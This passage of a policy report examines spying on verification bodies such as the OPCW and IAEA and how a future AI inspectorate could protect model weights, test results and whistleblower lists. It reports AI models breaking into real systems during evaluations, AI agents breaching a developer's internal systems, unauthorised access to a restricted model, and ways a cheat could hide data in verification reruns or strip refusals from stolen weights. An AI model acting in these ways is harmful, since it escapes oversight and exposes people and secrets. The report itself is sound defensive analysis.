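The headquarters was the weak point in few of these cases. The GRU got into WADA's database with the login of an Olympic official in Rio, the Novichok papers leaked from a government that had received them lawfully, and the Americans may have recorded Mohamed ElBaradei's calls from the Iranian end. The only proven attack on a headquarters network was in The Hague, and it failed. The Arak inspection questions may be an exception to this pattern, since they probably came from the secretariat. Better security at headquarters would not have prevented most of the known losses.

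The amount of data stolen is a poor guide to how much a theft matters. The GRU got a mailbox of more than 90,000 messages at the American anti-doping agency. Iran's officials had a list of 18 questions about one site, which was enough to spoil an inspection. The intruder who opened the account of a single runner, Yuliya Stepanova, could have learned where to find her. Software that detects bulk copying might have caught the mailbox theft, but it would probably miss someone opening a single record, and it cannot stop a person from memorising a name or an inspection date.

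### Why spying is not clearly illegal

States punish foreign spies under their own criminal law, which is how American prosecutors could charge the GRU officers. But states also spy abroad, and no general treaty forbids this in peacetime.

Some lawyers argue that this kind of spying violates sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (Terry, 2024) describes a dispute over whether a foreign service violates sovereignty merely by copying data from a server. Some states and most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, think it does not if the copying causes no harmful effects on the target's territory. Terry rejects this view and argues that a recent African Union statement has made it very difficult to sustain. The statement matters because the union speaks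 for 55 states, but the governments best known for hacking verification bodies are not among them.

Even if Terry is right, sovereignty protects a verification body only indirectly. The Netherlands can object to GRU officers operating on its soil, but the OPCW has no territory of its own. If the host state is the one spying, there may be no other state in a position to complain.

### What the immunities cover

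International organisations therefore rely mainly on privileges and immunities, which states grant so that the organisations can work independently. Inviolability is the most useful of these against spies. Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025), who work for the International Committee of the Red Cross, explain in *Inviolability in the digital era* that it forbids a state to interfere with a protected building or file and obliges the state to protect it from others. They know of no treaty outside the law of privileges and immunities that specifically prohibits interference with an organisation's data.

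The OPCW's 1997 agreement with the Netherlands gives it strong protection. Dutch officials need the director-general's permission to enter its headquarters, though they may presume consent in a fire if they cannot reach him in time. Its archives, which are defined to include computer data, are inviolable "wherever located and by whomsoever held", and so are all its official communications. If the MIVD copied the OPCW's files or read its email, the Netherlands would clearly breach this agreement.

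The IAEA's agreement with Austria (1957) is older and vaguer. It makes the headquarters inviolable, but its definition of archives mentions films and sound recordings and omits computer data. This probably matters little, because the list is not exhaustive and lawyers widely accept that electronic records count.

A bigger problem is that a headquarters agreement binds only the organisation and its host, so the OPCW's agreement with the Netherlands does not bind Russia. Russia has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for immunities but leaves the details to separate agreements. One such agreement, between the OPCW and a member state, appears in Hungary's law database, Nemzeti Jogszabálytár, and also counts computer data as archives. Russia does not seem to have signed such an agreement.

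The IAEA has a broader treaty, approved by its board in 1959, under which its archives and documents are "inviolable, wherever located". Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975), East Germany's law gazette, printed the English text. *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025), the IAEA's list of parties to the treaty, shows 100, including Iran since 1974. If Iranian agents stole the inspection papers from the agency, Iran broke a rule that it had accepted 30 years earlier. The treaty does not bind the United States, which intercepted ElBaradei's calls, or Israel, which Iran accuses of exploiting the agency, because neither is a party.

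The treaty also allows the International Court of Justice to give an opinion on a dispute, which the parties must accept as decisive. Some states opted out. Belarus insisted that a dispute can go to the court only if all parties consent, according to the page *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. When the IAEA accused Iran in May 2025 of collecting its documents, the agency said this went against the spirit of collaboration and did not invoke the treaty.

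### The dispute over remote hacking

The older agreements were drafted with physical entry by police in mind, and it is disputed whether their wording also forbids hacking from another country.

In *Hacking international organizations* (2022), Buchan and Tsagourias examine in detail whether the immunities cover hacking. A shorter version of their argument, the Lieber Institute's *Hacking International Organizations* (2021), concludes that they do. On their reading, an organisation's premises include any network that runs on equipment inside its buildings, so breaking into that network is an unlawful intrusion wherever the hacker is. By that reasoning, it would not have mattered that the GRU's car was on the hotel's land. They think the protection of archives also covers files on outside servers, and they compare an email with a sealed diplomatic bag, whose contents no state may inspect.

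They extend these rules to states that have signed no relevant treaty through customary law, the unwritten rules that arise when states generally follow a practice and regard it as binding. The UN's immunities convention has 162 parties, and later treaties repeat much of its wording. The Dutch Supreme Court has held that an organisation can claim immunity from the courts under unwritten law even without an agreement. But that ruling was about lawsuits, and a court could accept that states generally bar lawsuits against international organisations while doubting that states generally refrain from spying on them.

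*Scenario 04* of the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online legal resource hosted by a NATO-accredited centre in Tallinn, takes a narrower view. It finds no general rule that specifically prohibits interference with an organisation's computer systems, so the organisation must identify a duty that the particular state owes it. The disagreement is partly over a 1949 opinion in which the International Court of Justice recognised the UN as a legal person able to bring claims. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that an organisation's immunities come with its legal personality and bind every state. The toolkit cites a passage in which the court said that a claim must rest on the breach of an obligation designed to help the organisation's staff do their work.

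The toolkit's reading seems safer for a state that has accepted no relevant treaty, because being able to bring a claim does not settle which rights the claimant has. Buchan and Tsagourias have the better argument about states that have accepted one, because a treaty that protects documents "wherever located" would mean little if it covered documents in a cabinet but not those on a computer.

Widespread spying by states does not weaken a treaty duty. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 02* makes this point about embassies, whose archives remain inviolable however often states hack them. The argument is harder to make about customary law, which depends on what states do.

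The Red Cross avoided the question by including explicit terms in its agreement with Luxembourg. The agreement, in force since September 2023, forbids Luxembourg to interfere with the organisation's premises, property or archives "by cyber means" and protects data in transit from interception. Raab-Gray and Marelli present these terms as a clarification of existing law. A sceptic could reply that the Red Cross would not have needed them if the law were already clear. The Red Cross also has an interest in a broad reading of the law, but the agreement binds Luxembourg whichever side is right.

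Immunity is weakest for documents that an organisation has given away. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that data stops being the organisation's own once the organisation gives up control of it. Raab-Gray and Marelli reply that keeping some control is enough for the data to remain the organisation's, and cite the International Court of Justice's 1980 ruling that Iran was still violating the American embassy's archives while militants held them. But the militants had seized those papers, whereas the OPCW chose to send its Novichok report to Vienna. The leak may have broken Austrian law and the OPCW's confidentiality rules, but it probably did not breach the OPCW's immunity.

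### What a host state must do

The Netherlands must exercise "due diligence" to protect the security and tranquillity of the OPCW's headquarters from anyone attempting unauthorised entry or causing a disturbance nearby. Austria has a similar duty towards the IAEA, but its clause mentions only tranquillity. Both hosts must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the use of neighbouring land does not obstruct the organisation's work. This wording fits the case of an antenna in a hotel car park fairly well.

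Due diligence requires a state to make an effort, not to succeed. The toolkit gives an invented case in which a host state is warned that hackers have entered an organisation's network, does nothing, and lets malicious software destroy the data. The state violates its agreement because it failed to act, not because the data was lost. It would have been entitled to some time to check whether the warning was credible. By this standard, the Dutch could have met their obligation even if the GRU had stolen the OPCW's passwords.

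If Luxembourg learns that a cyber operation is affecting the Red Cross's systems there, or is about to, it must notify the Red Cross "without undue delay". The OPCW's clause on protecting its headquarters contains nothing comparable, and it is unclear whether the Dutch told the OPCW about the four men before October 2018. Luxembourg's notification duty does not require it to stop the attack. Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that relying too heavily on a host's cyber defences could compromise an organisation's independence.

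If a host fails in its duty, the organisation can demand compensation. Lawyers disagree about whether it may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the other side comply. According to the toolkit, it may, but the fictional organisation in its example breaks the law by stopping its payments to the host without first giving notice. Such pressure works best against a host that receives money from the organisation. It would be hard to use against a spying member state whose cooperation the inspectors still need.

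### Whether any response deterred later spying

Expulsion was the only response in these cases that clearly prevented a loss, by stopping the operation in The Hague. It did not end the GRU's interest, since the phishing emails to the OPCW that NRC reported came only a month later.

The American indictment gave the best public account of how the GRU worked, which helps other organisations defend themselves. It also makes travel risky for the seven officers. There is little sign, though, that it changed the unit's behaviour. The "Fancy Bears" did stop releasing athletes' files in May 2018, but that was five months before the charges.

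The EU's sanctions added little, since they targeted four men whose names and faces had been public for almost two years. Publishing their identities in 2018 probably harmed the GRU more, because it lost the use of four men experienced in operations abroad. But the GRU could also learn from the disclosure which mistakes to avoid, such as keeping a taxi receipt or reusing equipment from earlier operations.

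No later case of a GRU team with an antenna outside a verification body has become public. Exposure may have made such trips less attractive, or later teams may have hidden better. Russia was still willing to put its people at risk in The Hague in 2022, when the Dutch kept a Russian spy from taking up an internship at the International Criminal Court. At most, the evidence shows that exposure made travel more dangerous for particular officers. Remote hacking remained nearly as safe as before.

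The other states faced even lighter consequences. The UN panel repeatedly described North Korean attacks on its members, but the attacks continued. In 2004, newspapers exposed the American interception of ElBaradei's calls, but the NSA still had permission to gather intelligence about the IAEA in 2010.

Prosecution may have more effect on insiders, who usually live where the police can arrest them. In Vienna, Egisto Ott was sentenced to prison, though for other spying, not for the Novichok papers. Johannes Peterlik's long suspension before his acquittal may discourage officials from leaking, but it may also make honest ones reluctant to ask for papers they need.

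## What an AI inspectorate would hold and who would want it

No international AI inspectorate exists. Researchers have drafted treaties that would create one, a few governments run institutes that test AI models before release, and six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. The institutes already see some of the confidential information an inspectorate would need, and the auditors probably will soon. Hackers have also broken into a company that supplies training data to several developers, which provides some evidence of how outside organizations lose such secrets.

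### Treaty drafts, test institutes and auditors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has published one of the fuller proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, that would limit AI training. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored facility.

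The coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips by combining supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and national intelligence. Inspectors would then have continuous physical access to the chips, at least at first. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and each would also check the other independently. The two governments with the strongest interest in each other's AI secrets would therefore run the system that collects them. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan "risks leaking sensitive information" but think it is worth pursuing.

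The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute, has a separate draft treaty. Under the treaty's Article X, member states would send the inspectorate their own intelligence about violations, and employees, contractors and officials could report violations to it in confidence. The inspectorate would have to protect state and commercial secrets, and anyone who disclosed a whistleblower's identity without authority would violate the treaty. These duties resemble the confidentiality rules of the IAEA and the OPCW, and would be about as weak against a foreign intelligence service.

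Government institutes already have part of this access. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said it had given the British institute and its American counterpart versions of its systems without protections, along with documents that included known vulnerabilities in its safeguards. This testing does not require the weights, because testers can send questions to a model running on the developer's computers.

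SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in early December 2026 to each hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, the companies are also to have minimum standards for internal controls, which should keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). To judge such controls, an auditor would presumably want test results and logs of what the models did. An auditor working for one company is very different from an international inspectorate, but a spy would find its files just as useful.

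### Developer data, type by type

The table sets out what an inspectorate might hold and the earlier case that each type of data most resembles.

| Data | Who would want it | Closest earlier case | What a thief must do to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rival developers, states, criminals | Novichok formula, though a formula is harder to use | Run them on enough chips |
| Training methods | Rival developers and their governments | Chemical firms' process diagrams at the OPCW, with no known theft | Train a model with them |
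| Computing records | Rivals, saboteurs, financial traders | Centrifuge and uranium figures in IAEA reports | Compare them over time |
| Results showing dangerous abilities | People who want to misuse a model, and the developer's opponents | Athletes' medical records | Publish them or repeat the test |
| Security weaknesses | Anyone planning a theft | A nuclear facility's protection plan, with no known theft | Attack before the developer fixes them |
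| Data-centre locations | Saboteurs, armed forces | The fuel plant at Isfahan | Reach or bomb the site |
| Names of key researchers | Recruiters, spies, possibly assassins | Iran's nuclear scientists | Find and approach the person |
| Names of whistleblowers | The state or company they reported | Informants in the leaked athletics files | Identify and punish them |

Someone who copies a model's weights has the working product, which was not true of anything stolen in the earlier cases. A stolen inspection plan helped Iran only if its officials prepared better answers, and an assassin with a scientist's name still had to find his home and follow his car. The developer cannot disable a stolen copy of the weights, and the thief can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Novichok formula in Marsalek's papers comes closest, but it is useless without a chemist, the ingredients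 and a laboratory.

The thief would need hardware to run the model. A model with 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 chips could hold it. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 25 would be roughly $800,000, plus the servers to house them. A medium-sized company or a criminal group could afford that. Under the proposed agreement, 25 chips outside a monitored facility would be illegal, so a treaty that worked would also make stolen weights harder to use. But someone who stored each number in half a byte, which usually lowers quality slightly, would need about 13 chips and might stay under the limit.

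An inspectorate could check chip use without asking for a copy of the model weights, but its inspectors would still work near machines that hold them. The Dutch discovered a Russian spy on his way to an internship at the International Criminal Court, which suggests that states would try to place their own people on the inspection team.

**Training methods** are probably what rival developers would want most after the weights. They also stay useful for longer, because a good method helps to build the next model after a stolen one has fallen behind. Many methods are short enough to explain in conversation, and even learning that an expensive approach failed could save a competitor months. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose also restricts research into better algorithms, and an inspector can hardly tell banned research from permitted research without understanding both. Security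 systems could not erase what inspectors learned, and some inspectors would later look for jobs in the industry.

**Computing records** include how many chips a developer has, when it used them and for how long. Inspectors would need them to check that developers kept to a limit on training. A rival could use them to estimate when the developer's next model is due and how large it will be. Regular reports on chips would help a saboteur measure the damage, as Abbasi said the IAEA's centrifuge figures did. Traders could also profit from the records. Marsalek used confidential OPCW papers to impress traders, and some AI developers are listed companies whose share price might fall on early news of a failed training run.

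**Test results** can embarrass a developer, as the athletes' files embarrassed WADA, because a frightening result is easy to publish without the context that explains it. Some results are dangerous in themselves. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, but both withheld the methods. Anyone who stole a full report of those tests would have learned how to attack the cryptography without needing the model.

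The developer being tested may itself spy on the inspectorate. If it learned the test questions in advance, it could train its model to pass, much as Iranian officials used the IAEA's questions about Arak.

Any serious inspection of how a developer guards its model weights would find **security weaknesses**. A report that listed an unlocked door or an unpatched server would help a thief break in until the developer fixed the problem, which can take months. An inspectorate that checked every developer would hold such reports on all of them, and a thief could use them to choose the easiest target.

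**Locations of data centres** are often already public, because large ones need planning permission and a lot of electricity, and satellites can photograph them. A leaked address would matter more for a site that a state had declared in confidence, and leaked floor plans or details of the power connection would help a saboteur even at a well-known site. After the bombing of Iran's declared sites, any government would hesitate to declare such places.

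**Names of key researchers** are mostly public too, because many researchers publish papers and describe their jobs online. It is harder for an outsider to learn which 20 of several thousand staff a project could not do without, but inspectors who interviewed staff would soon find out. The most likely use of that information is recruitment, either by a competitor offering a large salary or by an intelligence service making threats. Nobody has reported the killing of an AI researcher for being important to a project, and I would not expect it in peacetime, but the killings of Iran's nuclear scientists show that a state may kill researchers once it regards their work as a military threat.

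**The list of whistleblowers' names** would be the inspectorate's most dangerous file for its size. Under the draft Article X, whistleblowers include suppliers, officials and researchers, and protection extends to their families. An employee who reported a secret data centre in an authoritarian state would have far more to fear than the informants in the leaked athletics files.

The inspectorate would also have to protect its inspection plans. Under the same draft, a majority of the council must approve a surprise inspection, and the state then has 24 hours to let the team in. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. If the suspected state sat on the council or had an ally there, it would learn of the inspection before the 24 hours began. Iran needed months to demolish buildings, but a developer could delete files in an afternoon. The draft allows officials to watch the site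 and search people and vehicles leaving it, which would stop someone from carrying away chips but not from erasing a disk inside.

### Two terabytes and a few kilobytes

Stealing the 2-trillion-parameter model over a network would be conspicuous because the file is 2 terabytes. Copying it at 100 million bits per second would take about 44 hours, which gives a security team that monitors outgoing traffic time to notice. In May 2025 Anthropic described a defence based on this, which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. With a limit of one million bits per second, the same theft would take half a year.

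This protection has gaps. Over a link of 10 billion bits per second, which is ordinary inside a data centre, the copy takes 27 minutes. An insider who plugs in a drive that writes a gigabyte per second needs 33 minutes and sends nothing over the network. An inspector with lawful access to the building might have a better chance of making the copy than a hacker abroad.

No traffic monitor would pick out a stolen list of 200 researchers among ordinary emails. At 40 bytes for each name and employer, the list is 8 kilobytes, which the slower link carries in less than a thousandth of a second. The weights are 250 million times larger. A thief could also photograph the list with a phone or copy it by hand. The inspectorate's best chance of noticing would be a record of who opened the file, but that would not help if the thief had a good reason to open it. The same is true of inspection questions,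 most training methods and the names of whistleblowers, so a body could guard weights very well and still lose the information that gets people hurt.

### Attacks in 2026

AI has made ordinary hacking easier. On 3 November 2026 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Officials said at the time that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in step with the number of newly discovered software flaws (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

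The attackers combine hacking software originally written for security testers with cheap AI models that anyone can download. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found them exploiting old, familiar weaknesses, but faster and more persistently. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission. An inspectorate that did the basics well would be much safer than one that did not. But the GRU needed an officer to study a WADA employee's LinkedIn profile before sending a tailored link, and software can now do that for every employee at once.

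The strongest models are improving too. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two models solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The test contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in.

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed four days later may matter more to an inspectorate than to most organisations. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, to which both are moving their own systems by the first half of 2027. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell what an attacker could read. But a state can record encrypted messages today and keep them until it can decrypt them. A whistleblower's name will still be sensitive in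 20 years, so a new body would be wise to use the newer standards from its first day.

Outside contractors have already lost data. In spring 2026 Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that thousands of companies use to connect to AI services. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, twice the size of the model in the example above. If the claim is true, a theft that large can succeed when nobody is watching for it.

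The loss of personal data in the Mercor breach is better established than the loss of AI secrets. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that the breach exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and that at least seven class actions followed. Reports that AI developers' own datasets and project details had leaked were unconfirmed, but Meta took them seriously enough to suspend its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

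The Mercor data may then have helped with a second intrusion. In April a few people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported the access based on documents and a person familiar with the matter. One member reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from details in the Mercor leak, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor.

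The group could use Mythos but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could in principle shut them out. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that the leak was "bound to happen", because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. The OPCW has the same problem with its 193 member states. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easily amateurs had got in.

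*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that in October a security startup called Cathedral used AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, to reach Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents used flaws in business software Anthropic had bought from others. They saw pay details, job offers and internal messages, but Anthropic said they did not reach source code or weights, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Pay and job offers are a good guide to which researchers a company most needs to keep, and they were apparently easier to reach than the weights.

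An outside evaluator can also fail without leaking anything. During tests run by Irregular, a security firm, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real computer systems. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding had left the test machines connected to the internet. Irregular called the three incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and would not say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google later disclosed a breach of its own, and the four companies' announcements came out over seven weeks (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). One firm's mistake had affected four competitors. If the six companies that need an auditor by the end of December choose among the same few firms, they will share this risk, and an international inspectorate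 would extend it to every developer it checked.

### How well developers protect weights

Public estimates of weight security mostly go back to a 2024 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security by the attacker each should stop. Level one should stop amateurs, level three should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and level five should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They concluded that no developer could reach level five without years more work and government help.

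RAND's scale describes what protection requires but does not grade companies, so outsiders rely heavily on developers' own reports. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, aiming to stop most criminal groups but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted it. That aim roughly matches RAND's third level. In its December 2026 statement, Anthropic said that it and OpenAI had since tightened security around their most capable models, but gave no details. The Cathedral case is mildly reassuring because the agents did not reach the weights, but a startup that reports what it finds is a much weaker test than an intelligence service that stays hidden for months.

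A second copy of the weights would make theft more likely even if the inspectorate guarded it as well as the developer did. If each had a 10 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, and the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 19 per cent. The inspectorate would probably be less secure than the developer, because it would have to recruit from rival states and could not choose its members.

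## Ways to reduce what an AI inspectorate could lose

An inspectorate cannot lose data it never collected, so the best protection is to check a developer's claims and leave the files where they are. Designers of nuclear warhead inspections met this problem first, because a detailed measurement can show that a warhead is genuine but also reveal its design. American national laboratories therefore worked on information barriers, which let an instrument take the full measurement but keep the reading inside a protected system. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a mask of unknown composition that scrambles the reading, so inspectors can compare a warhead with a reference copy but cannot work out its design.

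Confidentiality-preserving verification could similarly keep the inspectorate from holding an AI developer's model weights and training methods. But it covers only the computing that the developer has declared, and parts of it have not yet been built.

### Checking a computation without taking the files

The method relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Changing one character of a file changes its hash completely, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit where a data centre's cables meet the outside world and hash the data passing in both directions. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the developer stores the files for as long as the agreement requires.

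Later the inspector picks some hashes at random. The developer loads the matching files, together with the model and settings that produced them, into a sealed computer that both sides have examined. The computer checks that the files still match their hashes, repeats the calculation, compares the result with the recorded output, and tests whether the work kept to the rules. It outputs only a yes or no, with a cryptographic signature that shows which machine gave the answer, and then erases everything else. The computer could be in the developer's data centre. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, would put it in a neutral country instead.

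The developer has to hand over the hashes before it learns which ones the inspector will pick. This order would have spoiled Iran's preparations for the Arak inspection, when officials had the IAEA's 18 questions and could adjust their answers. Once a developer has delivered its hashes, it cannot change a file without the file failing to match its hash, even if it steals the inspector's whole list. Leaked test questions would still help a developer that trained its model on them before hashing began.

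A hash hides a long file well, but not a short one with few possible contents. Someone who held the hash of a researcher's name could hash every name in the staff directory and look for the match. Developers can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before they hash it.

The inspector needs surprisingly few checks. If a share f of the outputs breaks the rule and the inspector checks k of them at random, the probability of catching at least one is

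1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1 per cent of outputs break the rule, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one breach. That chance is almost the same for a million outputs as for a billion. Rarer breaches need more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect misreporting in 0.1 per cent of records with 96 per cent probability.

The formula assumes that the test recognises every breach it checks. If it recognises only half of them, the effective share falls to 0.5 per cent and 300 checks find a breach about 78 per cent of the time. The result also depends on what the inspector samples. A banned training run may leave one file among a billion harmless chatbot answers, and 300 random picks would have roughly a one-in-three-million chance of hitting it. An inspector looking for such a run would do better to sample chip time, because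 300 samples would have the same 95 per cent chance of catching a run disguised as ordinary work that used 1 per cent of the declared chip-hours.

### Where the method can fail

Cankaya and colleagues assume that their device covers every route out of the building, and they rely on physical monitoring to find hidden cables or radio transmitters. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it would not stop the work itself.

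Reruns also have to match the original, but AI chips often give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check that already works when a model always picks its most likely next word. Under normal settings, the provider would also have to share how it makes random choices. The check needs the model weights, which is a good reason to run it on a sealed computer.

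If an inspector tolerates small differences when repeating an AI's calculations, a cheat can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheat could hide 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). Across 200,000 chips at full capacity, that is 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, since it assumes that the cheat controls every output. Software that repeats calculations exactly would reduce the amount a cheat could hide, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released some in 2026.

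The sealed computer is the hardest part to get both sides to accept, because some processor has to read the actual files for the rerun. With the hashing device, each side relies only on its own electronics. A passive splitter, a piece of optical fibre that divides the light in a cable, gives the developer a copy of everything the inspector receives. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". They also warn that in some futures the data inside it would be among a government's greatest secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

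Confidential computing is the nearest thing today to a sealed computer. The chip encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and it signs a hash of the software it is running so that outsiders can check what will happen to their data. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used it to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. The testers did not see the weights, and the design kept the questions from Google.

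The testers still had to take much on trust. They could not inspect all of Google's code, because the engineers judged it too much work to remove the proprietary parts. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched its published source. Google's own services signed and checked the proof of what was running. The usual argument for confidential computing is that a cloud provider and a chipmaker are unlikely to conspire against a customer, but this argument is weaker when the cloud provider also owns the model under test. The testers, a friendly non-profit organisation, accepted these limits, though an inspector working for a rival government probably would not.

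In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models. But its makers did not design it to withstand great powers, and Harack writes that betting against the United States or China might be "foolhardy" if either tried hard to break it.

Even a yes-or-no answer can leak information, because an inspector who rigged the test could make the answer depend on a secret, such as whether a particular name is on a staff list. At 300 answers a day, a dishonest inspector could in theory extract an 8-kilobyte list of 200 researchers in about seven months. Extracting a two-terabyte model would take more than 100 million years. The developer can guard against this by reading the test code before it runs, as the scheme of Harack and colleagues allows. The developer would probably also notice if about half of the answers suddenly became failures.

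Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also expected cheats to get around the technical methods until researchers solved a list of open problems. The Google test has since worked on a single chip, but the largest models need many. Its organisers found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The hashing device is still a design. A software simulation of it handled about 39 million bits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, though faster equipment for similar jobs exists. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

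The idea has at least drawn interest from both Chinese and Western researchers. In their joint paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine several ways to check AI commitments. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

### Undeclared work and the secrets that remain

Sampling covers only declared data centres. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden ones as a separate task, and recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. States could start using these methods soon because they need little new technology, but success depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people keep it secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also considers search warrants approved by an international judge whose appointment the host country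 had consented to.

Relying on whistleblowers and interviews brings back much of the espionage risk, because the inspectorate has to keep whistleblowers' names, interview notes and a list of places it suspects. A sealed computer can't protect these files, because investigators have to read them. Sealed computers therefore work best for protecting model weights and least well for the short lists that could get people hurt if they leaked.

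Sharing only a conclusion, without the data behind it, would have limited some of the earlier losses. If most users of WADA's database had received only a signed statement that an athlete's exemption was valid, the GRU's stolen login would have exposed fewer diagnoses and doses. An official in Vienna who received only a verdict on the Salisbury samples could not have lost the Novichok formula. But this method would not have protected Mohamed ElBaradei's phone calls, and it would not hide a bombed enrichment plant or stop an inspector from remembering which engineer answered the difficult questions.

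### Rules for the inspectorate

Inspectors will have to read some files themselves, and they can do so on the developer's premises. The IAEA and the OPCW already handle some sensitive plans this way, and Harack and colleagues note that Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. If the GRU had got into the OPCW's network in 2018, it could not have reached a document locked up at a factory. However, the developer can watch which pages the inspectors open and infer what they suspect. Inspectors can hide their interest by asking for many more files than they need.

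When the inspectorate has to keep a file, it can split access to it. Harack and colleagues describe encrypting data with two keys, so that neither side can read it alone. If each key has a 10 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year and the risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets both is 1 per cent. With two complete copies, the chance that at least one is stolen is 19 per cent under the same assumptions. A second key would have made the Olympic official's password in Rio useless on its own. It would not have stopped officials who were entitled to read the paper from leaking it. Splitting access also lets each key holder block the other from reading the file, so a state under investigation should never hold a key to the evidence against it.

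Sending reports to fewer governments makes a leak much less likely. If each government has a one-in-200 chance of losing a report, cutting the recipients from 193 to ten lowers the chance of a leak from about 62 per cent to about 5 per cent. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the council of the United States and China chooses which other states receive sensitive information. Such a limit would have made the Austrian leak less likely, but members that did not receive the information would have to trust a finding they could not examine.

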